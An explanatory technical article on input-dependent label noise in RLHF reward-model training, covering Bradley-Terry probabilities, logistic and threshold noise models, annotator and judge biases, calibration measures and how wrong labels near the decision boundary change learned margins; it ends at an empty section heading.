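# Input-dependent label noise in reward model training, and how calibration and uncertainty measures detect it

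## Reward models, preference labels and what counts as a wrong label

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better responses. Developers use one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns scores that fit their choices, and a language model then learns to write responses that score well. Some of the annotators' choices are wrong. Researchers call these errors label noise, and the noise is input-dependent when some examples are more likely to be mislabeled than others. In preference data, many errors occur in pairs of nearly equal quality. Calibration and uncertainty measures can help find suspect labels without going back to the annotators.

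### From a comparison to a probability

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label that marks one as better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four annotators. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and lists factors to consider. The other is a 53-word reply that the choice depends on personal preference.

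Suppose a reward model gives the long response a score of 1.2 and the short one 0.4. The usual way to turn two scores into a probability is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams from match results:

P(response 1 is better) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference r₁ − r₂ is the predicted reward margin. Here it is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the predicted probability that the long response is better is 69%. Swapping the two responses turns the margin into −0.8 and the probability into 0.31. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the margin nor the probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore points out that only the gap between two scores, and not a single score, can be interpreted as a probability.

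Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the response that the label marks as the winner and r_l the score of the loser. If the annotator chose the long response, the necklace pair contributes a loss of 0.37 (in natural logarithms). If the annotator chose the short one, it contributes 1.17. The difference between the two losses always equals the size of the margin, so at a predicted margin of 6 a contradicting label costs about 6 where an agreeing one costs almost nothing.

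The function σ equals one half only at zero, so the decision boundary is the set of pairs with zero margin, where r₁ = r₂ and the preferred response changes. The boundary separates pairs rather than individual responses, so two excellent or two dreadful answers can lie on it. True and predicted rewards give different boundaries. A pair with a true margin of 0.1 and a predicted margin of −0.3 lies between them, and the model ranks its two responses in the wrong order.

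Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give a set of assumptions under which human choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve. Each response has a fixed true reward. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's reward and picks the response with the higher total. The differences between these biases follow a standard logistic distribution. The share of annotators who choose the first response is then exactly σ(true margin). Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives the Thurstone model. They also stress that the data are sparse. A public arena that ranked 130 chatbots used more than 1.7 million comparisons, whereas a response in a reward-model dataset typically appears in only one. If that comparison is labeled wrongly, there is no other label on the same pair to correct it.

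### What a label can be wrong about

On the plainest definition, a wrong label contradicts the sign of the true reward margin: it favours the response with the lower true reward. Even this leaves room for two ways of counting. Under the Bradley-Terry assumptions, 31% of attentive annotators would pick the worse response of a pair whose true margin is 0.8, simply because their tastes differ from the average. Sun and colleagues count every such choice as an annotation error. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, do not. They treat the Bradley-Terry draw as the true label and reserve the word "flip" for a later stage, in which distraction or tampering reverses it with some probability ρ. If p is the probability of a label before that stage, its probability afterwards is

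(1 − ρ)·p + ρ·(1 − p)

With p = 0.69 and ρ = 0.1, this gives 0.65. If an annotator reads both responses carefully but has a minority taste, their label is wrong on one account and correct on the other.

Nobody observes true rewards, so experiments need a stand-in. Sun and colleagues used openly available reward models as "golden" annotators on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, and added errors deliberately. The simulated annotator picks the truly better response with probability σ(β·|true margin|), where β represents skill. At β = 0 the choice is random, and the error rate approaches zero as β grows. Values of β from 0.5 to 10 produced error rates from 38% down to 5%. The experimenter knows the correct label for every pair, but one network's scores define what is correct, and the errors follow a curve that the experimenter chose.

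The other common choice is to treat a dataset's original labels as correct and flip some of them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the training portions of three public datasets and leaves the test portions unchanged. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) flips up to 40% of the labels. This approach ignores any errors already in the dataset, some of which the flips will correct. If 20% of the original labels are wrong and an experimenter flips a random 20% of all labels, 32% end up wrong, and one flip in five corrects an error. A detector that rightly leaves a corrected label unflagged is then scored as having missed a wrong one.

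Pan and colleagues defend their choice of datasets using Cleanlab, a software tool that flags probable label errors. It flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the examples in the three datasets they used, compared with 39% in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons) and 48% in SHP, another set of human preferences. These flags are not confirmed errors. Pan and colleagues also score one response at a time, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record comparisons. A response that was preferred to a worse one can still look poor by itself, so part of the high figures may come from converting comparisons into labels for single responses.

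A panel of people is closer to what the label is supposed to measure, provided the panel is large. If 60% of a population prefers response A, a majority of three randomly chosen people will favour B about 35% of the time. With 101 people, this happens about 2% of the time. Real panels are small, with four annotators in MultiPref and three to five in HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs.

On some pairs, neither label is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues searched the individual votes in both datasets for pairs on which annotators disagreed about the better response, leaving out those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The necklace question is an example, because some people want the factors laid out and others want two sentences. The researchers found that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such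 as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and they concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. They sorted the disagreements by hand on small samples, and three of them who sorted the same 50 examples per dataset agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.59 and 0.58). The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but it is hard to dispute that many pairs are ambiguous.

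Developers commonly reduce several votes to the majority's choice, which hides ambiguous preferences because a three-to-two split produces the same label as a five-to-zero vote. Published noise rates also combine ambiguous preferences with incorrect ones. Liang and colleagues cite rates of 20% to 40% across various scenarios, but they count both kinds as noise, so the share of labels that contradict a clear true margin may be a good deal lower.

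### Uniform, class-dependent and input-dependent noise

The flip probability ρ(x) is the probability that the label of pair x is wrong. Under uniform noise, ρ(x) is the same for every pair, easy or hard. Liang and colleagues assume uniform noise, as does much of the earlier work on noisy preferences.

Under class-dependent noise, the chance of each wrong label depends only on the example's true class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes this noise with a table of probabilities T_ij, the chance that an example of true class i receives label j, and uses the same table for all inputs. This makes sense for image data, where people may mistake a truck in a blurred picture for a car more often than for a frog.

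In preference data the two classes are "the first response is better" and "the second response is better", so swapping the responses moves a comparison from one class to the other. Liang and colleagues conclude that class-dependent and uniform noise are equivalent here. For example, suppose annotators favour whichever response comes first, so that they mislabel 10% of the pairs whose first response is better and 30% of the pairs whose second response is better. If each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, its flip probability is (10% + 30%) / 2 = 20%, whatever the texts contain.

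The reduction depends on that random order. If a dataset always shows a newer model's response second, the bias towards the first response still makes the label noise depend on the input. The argument also does not apply to labels on single responses, such as the "good" and "bad" labels that Pan and colleagues derive from ratings, because there is no pair whose order can be swapped to reverse the label.

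Input-dependent noise, also called instance-dependent or feature-dependent noise, is the general case, in which ρ(x) varies with the pair. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) analysed it for two-class problems, with flip probabilities that depend on both the example and its true label. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) still described it as little studied because it is complex to model. Many properties of a pair could make the flip probability vary. Xu and colleagues, for example, let it depend on response length, since long texts tire the annotator.

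Margin-dependent noise is input-dependent noise that is most frequent where the true margin is small. Sun and colleagues simulate annotators with this kind of noise, using a flip probability of ρ(x) = σ(−β·|true margin|). At β = 1, this probability is 50% at a margin of 0, 12% at a margin of 2 and under 2% at a margin of 4. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) applies the same curve to labels that record which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference, so most flips occur when the two preferences are similar in strength.

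Uniform and input-dependent noise can produce the same average error rate. If the flip probability is 2% for the easy half of a dataset's pairs and 38% for the hard half, the average is 20%, the same as under uniform noise of 20%. A correction tuned to 20% would then adjust far too much for noise in the easy half and far too little in the hard half.

### Calibration, overconfidence and entropy

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the first response should be preferred in 70% of the pairs to which the model assigns 0.7. The model is overconfident if its probabilities are more extreme than the frequencies. Accuracy does not guarantee calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that modern networks became less well calibrated even as their classification errors fell. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), however,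 found that reward models that are well calibrated on RewardBench 2, where the model must pick the best of four responses, also tend to be accurate, though the correlation is imperfect.

For a single pair, the model's confidence is the probability of whichever response it scores higher, a number between 0.5 and 1. A reliability diagram groups pairs into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin, here the share of pairs on which the prediction agrees with the label. On the diagonal, confidence equals accuracy (*VOLTA* (2026) reads any departure from that line as miscalibration), and points below it mean overconfidence. An invented set of 200 pairs gives three such points:

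| Mean confidence | Pairs | Predictions that match the label | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80 | 44 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The diagram shows the whole range of confidence, an advantage that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) sets against scores that compress everything into one number. The most common of those scores is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

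ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |confidence in bin b − accuracy in bin b|

For the table, this is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.095. The result depends on the choice of bins, and researchers often use ten of equal width.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

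Brier = (1/N) · Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

If every pair in the table has exactly the mean confidence of its bin, and the event is agreement with the label, the Brier score is 0.226. Perfect calibration, with each confidence replaced by the true frequency, lowers it only to 0.215, which comes from outcomes that vary within each bin. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) mentions this weakness and an opposite one in the ECE, which can be zero even when the confidences don't distinguish between pairs. Suppose a model makes the same 200 choices but gives each a confidence of 0.655, its overall accuracy. All the pairs fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is 0, although the model no longer separates easy pairs from hard ones. Its Brier score is still 0.226.

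Neither score distinguishes overestimates from underestimates. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), a study of models that score reasoning steps, therefore adds a one-sided Brier score that counts only overestimates.

Predictive entropy measures how spread out a probability is and involves no outcome at all:

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

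Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. The necklace pair, at p = 0.69, has an entropy of 0.89 bits; a pair at p = 0.95 has 0.29. Since p depends only on the predicted margin, high entropy means that a pair is close to the predicted decision boundary. The necklace pair has the same entropy whichever response the annotator chose, but its loss more than triples if the label contradicts the prediction. High entropy also does not show whether people disagree about the pair or the network was trained on too few similar pairs.

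Calibration scores depend on the labels, so wrong labels can make them misleading. Suppose the first response is truly better in every pair of an easy group, but 20% of the labels are wrong. A model that gives the first response a 0.8 probability of being better is perfectly calibrated against the labels but underconfident about the truth, while a model that gives it 0.99 is nearly right about the truth but looks badly overconfident. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reduces this problem by using labels that GPT-4o and human annotators had verified. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of only 2.76%, but first passes the predicted margin through a function σ(a·margin + b), with a and b fitted on half of the test data, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated the raw margins are.

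### What reaches the policy

The language model that learns from the reward model's scores is called the policy. If its developer only samples several responses from it and keeps the one with the highest score, calibration is irrelevant, because any rescaling that preserves the order selects the same response. Park and colleagues note this for step-by-step reward models. A wrong order does harm, because choosing the highest score favours responses that the reward model overrates.

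The size of the margin also affects reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, with weight λ, for drifting away from the starting model. The best policy multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by e^(margin/λ). With λ = 1, a predicted margin of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 2.2 and a margin of 3 multiplies them by 20, so an inflated margin on a near-tie makes the policy favour one response much more than it should.

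Pan and colleagues measured the effect on the tuned model's answers. They trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, used them to tune the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, and had another language model judge the answers. A reward model trained to set aside suspect labels modestly raised the safety score, from 0.727 to 0.745 on the HarmBench test and from 0.217 to 0.268 on a second test, FFT. Xu and colleagues cite a much larger effect from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), who reported that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can cut the win rate by 30%. According to Liang and colleagues, that figure concerns direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

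## Why close comparisons get the most wrong labels

An annotator who compares two responses judges how much better one is than the other. This perceived margin differs from the true margin because annotators have their own tastes, read in a hurry or miss things. The label is wrong when the difference favours the worse response and is larger than the true margin. A small misjudgement can reverse a true margin of 0.2, but it takes a large one to reverse a true margin of 3. If misjudgements are about equally large on all pairs, the error rate is highest near the decision boundary, where the true margin is zero. Some causes of error don't follow this pattern and also produce wrong labels on pairs that are not close.

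### The logistic noise model

The logistic noise model turns this argument into a formula, the same one that governed the simulated annotators of skill β:

ρ(x) = σ(−β·|true margin|)

With β = 1, the annotator mislabels 45% of pairs with a true margin of 0.2, 27% with a margin of 1, and 5% with a margin of 3. The rate rises toward 50% as the margin shrinks to zero. At a margin of zero, neither response is better, so no label can be wrong.

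Sun and colleagues derive this curve from fixed differences between annotators, but note that randomness in the comparison itself leads to the same formula. When judging the same pair twice, someone with an unusual but stable taste repeats the choice, while someone who wavers may reverse it. Both explanations fit a dataset with one label per pair equally well.

If misjudgements follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the logistic one (1.81), the error rates at margins of 0.2, 1 and 3 are 46%, 29% and 5%, almost the same as the logistic rates. At a margin of 6, the logistic rate is 0.25%, about five times the normal rate of 0.05%. The choice of distribution therefore mainly affects how often a simulation mislabels pairs with large margins.

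A single value of β also assumes that all prompts are equally easy to judge. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, drop that assumption by dividing the true margin by a noise scale q that depends on the prompt:

P(response 1 is better) = σ((r₁ − r₂) / q)

A margin of 1 leads to 12% wrong labels on a clear prompt with q = 0.5 and 38% on a vague prompt with q = 2, so whether a pair is close depends on the prompt as well as on the two rewards. The prompt's effect can't be separated from the rewards' effect using the labels, because doubling both the margin and q leaves every probability unchanged.

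Most of the wrong labels can lie farther from the boundary even when the error rate is highest close to it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs with a true margin of 0.2, 3,000 with a margin of 1 and 6,000 with a margin of 3. With β = 1, the expected numbers of wrong labels are 450, 807 and 285. The closest pairs have the highest error rate but contribute only 29% of the errors, so a search limited to them would miss the rest.

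Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show how many label errors the logistic model can produce in a realistic collection of responses. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from one language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and split them into 300 pairs per prompt. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true rewards. They then labeled every pair twice, once by always choosing the response with the higher reward and once by drawing the label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, which is the logistic model with β = 1. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6% of the 300,000 pairs.

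The logistic curve gives an error rate of 33.6% at a margin of 0.68. Many of the pairs must therefore have been close, which is plausible because both responses in every pair came from the same model. The percentage also depends on the scale of the 70-billion-parameter model's rewards, so the simulation does not estimate how often people make mistakes. If every pair had a margin of 0.68, doubling the rewards would lower the error rate to 20% without changing how the responses rank.

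More data still helped even with a third of the labels changed. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons and measured the true reward of the responses the models selected. With both clean and noisy labels, the best reward grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward models, this formula explained 99% of the variation with clean labels and 95% with noisy ones.

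### The threshold noise model

The threshold model is cruder. It reverses every label below a chosen margin τ and leaves all the others alone:

ρ(x) = 1 if |true margin| < τ, and 0 otherwise

Inside this band, labels are consistently wrong under the threshold model but slightly more often right than wrong under the logistic model. When a network learns from many similar pairs, the logistic model's errors partly cancel and the network still slightly favors the better response, whereas each further label from the threshold model strengthens its preference for the worse one.

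The threshold model can also produce preferences that no set of scores can fit. For example, suppose three responses A, B and C to the same prompt have true rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and τ is 0.5. The margins between A and B and between B and C are both 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the labels wrongly favour B over A and C over B. The margin between A and C is 0.6, so that label correctly favours A. The labels therefore rank A above C, C above B and B above A. A reward model gives each response one number, so it has to contradict at least one of these labels.

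A real annotator is unlikely to reverse every close comparison. Someone who cannot see differences smaller than τ has to guess and will be right half the time, so replacing the 1 in the formula with one half describes them better. The full reversal is useful mainly as a stress test, because it puts as many errors as possible into the band near the boundary.

In *Class-Wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty and Detect Label Mistakes*, Marks, Griffin and Corso (2024) tested a similar kind of noise in image classification. This "confidence-based" noise gives wrong labels to images near the boundary between two classes. They trained a small network for each class to compress and reconstruct the features of its images, then divided the reconstruction error of an image's labelled class by the lowest error among the other classes. A ratio above 1 means another class fits the image better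 than its label does.

With only two classes, a wrong label inverts this ratio. A clear image might go from 0.5 to 2, and an image near the boundary from 0.95 to 1.05. Across 19 image datasets, Marks and colleagues found that the average ratio increased with the amount of noise, but that each confidence-based error contributed less to the increase than a randomly placed one. Wrong labels near a boundary are therefore hard to distinguish from correct ones using this measure. The size of the effect may not carry over to reward models, because a preference label compares two responses rather than assigning a class to a single image.

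### Fatigue, missed details and misleading features

The error rate peaks at the boundary because the two responses there are nearly equal in quality. Other causes of error change the shape of the curve. The table gives the flip probability for five hypothetical annotators, each based on the logistic model with β = 1.

| Annotator | True margin 0.2 | True margin 1 | True margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
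| Attentive (β = 1) | 45% | 27% | 5% |
| Tired (β = 0.3) | 49% | 43% | 29% |
| Notices the decisive detail 40% of the time, otherwise guesses | 48% | 41% | 32% |
| Adds 1 to the reward of whichever response comes first, in random order | 46% | 31% | 7% |
| Adds 1.5 to the reward of the longer response, when the shorter one is better | 79% | 62% | 18% |

Fatigue lowers β. A tired annotator still makes the most errors on close pairs, but most of the errors added by fatigue occur on pairs with wider margins. At a margin of 0.2, an attentive annotator is already close to guessing, so fatigue raises the error rate by only about 4 percentage points, compared with 24 at a margin of 3. Xu and colleagues assume that long texts cause more fatigue, and two long responses need not be close in quality.

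A missed detail can make a clear difference in quality look like a tie. Suppose that two answers about a medicine are identical except that one recommends 5 milligrams and the other 50. The true margin is large because one answer is dangerous. An annotator who knows the correct dose and reads carefully will see this, but one who skims will think the answers are the same and guess. If annotators notice the difference 40% of the time and guess the rest of the time, they mislabel 32% of such pairs at a true margin of 3. These pairs seem close to the annotator even though their true margin is large. Program code and long calculations offer many chances for this kind of mistake, because a single character can decide which response is correct.

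Misleading features, such as length, push the perceived margin towards one response. Suppose an annotator takes length as a sign of thoroughness and adds 1.5 to the reward of the longer response. The annotator will then mislabel most pairs in which the shorter response is better by less than 1.5. When the longer response is better, the same bias reduces errors, and at a margin of 1 the error rate drops from 27% to 8%. Confident wording, tidy formatting or flattery can have the same effect. The flip probability therefore depends on which response has the misleading feature, and two pairs with the same true margin can have very different error rates.

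Adding annotators does not remove errors that they share. When ten people have different tastes, their misjudgements partly cancel, so the majority is more reliable than any one of them. But if all ten overrate long responses by 1.5, and the shorter response in a pair is better by 1, the majority will probably choose the wrong one, and a larger panel makes this more likely.

The problem is more serious when a language model does the labelling, because a single model's biases may affect an entire dataset. Answer length is known to bias such judges. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a language model to compare a system's answers with reference answers, and Khorasani and colleagues report a "length-controlled" win rate on it, which adjusts the judge's verdicts for differences in length.

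A strong preference for length can cause errors even when one response is clearly better. A judge that adds 4 to the longer response's score mislabels 73% of the pairs in which the shorter response is better by 3. The same could happen if a judge overrates text that resembles its own.

A judge may also favour the response it reads first. If the order is random, this bias helps the better response as often as the worse one, so the average error rate still depends only on the size of the true margin. The bias raises the error rate somewhat at every margin, but the rate is still highest near zero. Position bias in randomly ordered data therefore produces margin-dependent noise, unlike length bias, which produces input-dependent noise because its effect also depends on features of the input other than the margin.

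### How agreement changes with preference strength

Testing this argument on real annotators requires several votes on each pair and some measure of how close the pair is. HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences from NVIDIA, provides both. Its annotators record which response is better and how strongly they prefer it, on a scale from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues held out one annotator's vote at a time and, when the other annotators were unanimous, checked whether it agreed with their choice.

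| Strength according to the other annotators | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

All of the disagreement, about 118 votes, was on the weakest preferences. The strongest and weakest groups differed by 3.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 4.3). The difference was similar, at 4.2 points, in the larger training portion of the dataset, which has 57,566 votes. The held-out annotator did not contribute to the strength rating, so the result is not simply due to one person's hesitation affecting both measures.

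The agreement is remarkably high, however. The 7,165 held-out votes came from 2,467 comparisons, and these totals fit exactly if each comparison had three votes, with 2,349 unanimous and 118 split two to one. The count would then include all three votes from each unanimous comparison but only the dissenting vote from each split one, because holding out either of the other votes leaves two that disagree. That would mean 95% of the comparisons were unanimous. Annotators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 disagreed far more often, which suggests that NVIDIA may have selected for agreement when it prepared the HelpSteer3 data. If so, many of the closest pairs would be missing from the audit or would have lost their dissenting votes.

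The logistic curve raises the same suspicion. If all pairs in the weakest group were alike and the annotators voted independently, 96.35% agreement would mean that each annotator chose the less popular response only 3.5% of the time. With β = 1, this is the error rate at a margin of 3.3, far from the boundary. Either people who call a response slightly better are usually right, or the remaining votes make them look more reliable than they were.

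Preference strength is also an imperfect substitute for the true margin. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* notes that annotators who agree on the better response may still score the strength of their preference differently, so one person's 1 can be another person's 2. Khorasani and colleagues add that a strong preference might reflect a large difference in quality or an ordinary difference on a prompt that is easy to judge. Their audit supports a link between weak preferences and unreliable labels, but it cannot determine the shape of the curve.

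Near-ties do not seem to explain all the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues left near-ties out when they counted disputed pairs, and they still found many in both datasets. Overall agreement was also low. They report a quadratically weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

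When annotators have different preferences, whether a pair counts as close depends on whose reward is treated as true. Suppose that half the population prefers a detailed answer by a margin of 3 and the other half prefers a short answer by the same amount. The average margin is zero, so the pair lies on the decision boundary, and the logistic model correctly predicts an even split. But each annotator has a clear preference, and the votes split because those preferences differ, not because annotators make mistakes. Asking them to read more carefully would therefore not change the votes, as it might if the two responses were nearly equal.

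People agree more often when the items they compare are clearly different. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a test in which eight people judged which of two captions better matched its image. Pairs of judges agreed on 95% of the comparisons on average, and the majority always matched the reference ratings. The paper gives one reason for the high agreement: many of the comparisons involved large differences in those ratings, such as 1 against 4. The reported averages combine close and distant comparisons, so they do not show how quickly agreement declines as the difference shrinks.

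### Similar responses are not always close in quality

In *REAL*, Zhang, Molybog and colleagues (2024) measured the difficulty of a pair by how similar its two responses were. They averaged a language model's internal activations over all the words of each response to get a list of numbers called an embedding. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two embeddings in each pair of the HH-RLHF dataset. The half of the pairs with more similar responses became the "hard" set, and the other half became the "easy" set.

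To compare label quality, Zhang, Molybog and colleagues drew 200 pairs from the easy and hard sets, using embeddings from three models, and had GPT-4 choose the better response again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label most often on easy pairs, less often on a random sample, and least often on hard pairs. The researchers conclude that hard pairs contain more incorrect labels.

But GPT-4 also makes mistakes, probably more when the responses are similar. Suppose the original annotators mislabel 10% of the pairs in both sets, while GPT-4 mislabels 10% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the easy pairs and 70% of the hard ones. Agreement drops by 12 points even though the original labels are equally accurate in both sets. Also, with samples of 200 and agreement rates around 65%, two samples have to differ by more than about 9 points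 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Even if the original labels are worse on similar pairs, similarity and true margin are different properties. The two medicine answers that differ only in the dose have nearly identical embeddings and a large true margin. Two excellent essays that take different approaches have dissimilar embeddings and a margin near zero. A connection exists in one direction if the reward changes smoothly across the embedding space. If the reward can change by at most L for each unit of distance, then

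|true margin| ≤ L · distance between the embeddings

If reward changes smoothly with a response's embedding, similar responses must have a small margin, but dissimilar ones can have a margin of any size. The hard set would then contain mostly close pairs, while the easy set would mix close and distant ones. A single wrong digit breaks the smoothness assumption, because it barely moves the embedding but changes the quality of the answer a lot.

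Zhang, Molybog and colleagues also trained language models on each set with direct preference optimisation. In every comparison on HH-RLHF, models trained on easy pairs beat the starting model somewhat more often than models trained on hard pairs did. For Llama2-7B, the win rates on harmlessness were 72% with easy pairs and 66% with hard pairs, and on helpfulness they were 80% and 78%. Each rate comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of at least 4 points, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance. The advantage may come from cleaner labels, but a model may also learn more about what to change from two very different responses, even if every label is correct.

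A second experiment used SHP2, a collection of Reddit posts with several answers each, and took the labels from readers' votes. The researchers chose a similar and a dissimilar pair of answers to the same post, so differences between prompts cannot explain the results. They first removed pairs in which the winner's score was less than 1.5 times the loser's, which excluded the nearest ties. Training on similar pairs still gave the worst results. Either wrong labels remained common among similar answers with clearly different scores, or similarity slows learning for reasons unrelated to the labels. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because nobody checked the labels against a better standard.

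Both kinds of evidence can miss wrong labels on pairs far from the boundary. When annotators share a preference for long answers, the held-out annotator in the HelpSteer3 audit agrees with the others even if all of them chose the worse response. GPT-4 may share that preference and confirm the wrong label. Measured agreement can therefore make wrong labels look more concentrated on close pairs than they are. A fairer test would sample pairs at every level of similarity and preference strength and have experts check them for errors in facts, code and calculations that ordinary annotators tend to miss.

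## What wrong labels near the boundary do to a reward model

Wrong labels near the decision boundary make a reward model less certain about close comparisons, but they don't always change which response it scores higher. With unlimited data, the model would still rank a close pair correctly if annotators' slips reversed fewer than half of their choices. But real datasets usually have one label per pair, and a large network can fit that label with high confidence even when it is wrong.

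### What unlimited data would teach

Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first response, and suppose that a slip then reverses the recorded choice with probability ρ, whichever response the annotator chose. As in Xu and colleagues' account of flipped labels, the probability that the label favours the first response is then

p′ = p(1 − ρ) + (1 − p)ρ = p(1 − 2ρ) + ρ

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

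p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(p − ½)

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed frequency, so a flexible network with unlimited data learns the noisy probability p′ instead of the clean probability p. While the flip rate ρ is below one half, p′ stays on the same side of one half as p, so the preferred response doesn't change, even if ρ differs from pair to pair. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, credit Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan with the general proof of this for two-class problems. At ρ = ½ the labels are coin tosses, and above it they favour the wrong response.

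Wrong labels reduce the model's confidence, and the reduction is greatest where ρ is largest. Take a close pair with a true margin of 0.4, so that p is 0.599. If slips reverse 30% of the choices, p′ is 0.539 and the learned margin is ln(0.539 / 0.461), or about 0.16. For a clear pair with a true margin of 3 and a flip probability of 2%, the probability falls only from 0.953 to 0.934, and the learned margin is 2.66. In a dataset with equal numbers of the two pairs, the average flip probability is 16%. The table compares this with uniform noise at the same average rate.

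| Flip probability | Learned margin, close pair | Learned margin, clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| 16% on both pairs | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| 30% on the close pair, 2% on the clear pair | 0.16 | 2.66 |

Uniform noise removes more than half of the clear pair's margin. Margin-dependent noise leaves most of it intact and shrinks the close pair's margin instead. The best policy trained on these rewards, with a drift penalty of weight λ = 1, multiplies the odds in favour of the better response in the clear pair by 20 if the labels are clean, by 14 under margin-dependent noise and by only 4 under uniform noise.

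Even rare errors on clear pairs noticeably lower the learned margin, however. The 2% flip probability lowers the clear pair's margin by 0.34, which is more than the 0.24 the close pair loses at a 30% flip probability. The learned margin cannot exceed ln((1 − ρ) / ρ), however large the true margin is. For ρ = 2%, this limit is 3.9, and the network would learn a true margin of 6 as 3.8.

Noise also raises the number of labels needed to find the better response. A developer who wants a 95% chance that the majority label on the close pair is right needs about 67 labels without slips and about 430 if slips reverse 30% of them. For close pairs, the number grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ρ)², which is 6.25 at ρ = 0.3 but 1.09 at ρ = 0.02. Margin-dependent noise adds the most errors to close pairs, which already need the most labels.

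### When slips favour one of the responses

The boundary can move at much lower error rates if slips favour one response. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, derive the general formula for two classes, with a separate flip probability for each:

p′ = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p + ρ₋

For a preference pair, ρ₊ is the probability that a mistake reverses a choice of the first response, and ρ₋ is the probability that a mistake reverses a choice of the second.

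Suppose the first response is longer and 40% of careful annotators prefer it. Slips reverse 10% of the choices for the longer response and 40% of the choices for the shorter one, perhaps because of a bias towards length. Then p′, the probability that a label favours the longer response, is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.6. The longer response now gets most of the labels, although slips have reversed only 28% of the choices and neither flip probability reaches one half. With these rates, the longer response gets most of the labels whenever more than 20% of careful annotators prefer it, and if careful annotators are evenly split, it gets 65% of them.

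More labels don't help here, because the model only learns the biased frequencies more accurately. A developer who knows an upper limit on both flip probabilities can still tell which response is better in some pairs. According to a theorem by Cheng and colleagues, if neither probability exceeds 30%, careful annotators prefer the first response when its observed share is above 65% and the second when that share is below 35%. The clear pair from the table is above the upper threshold at 93%, but the close pair, at 54%, is between the two, so its labels alone cannot show which response is better.

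### Noise that no single set of rewards can fit

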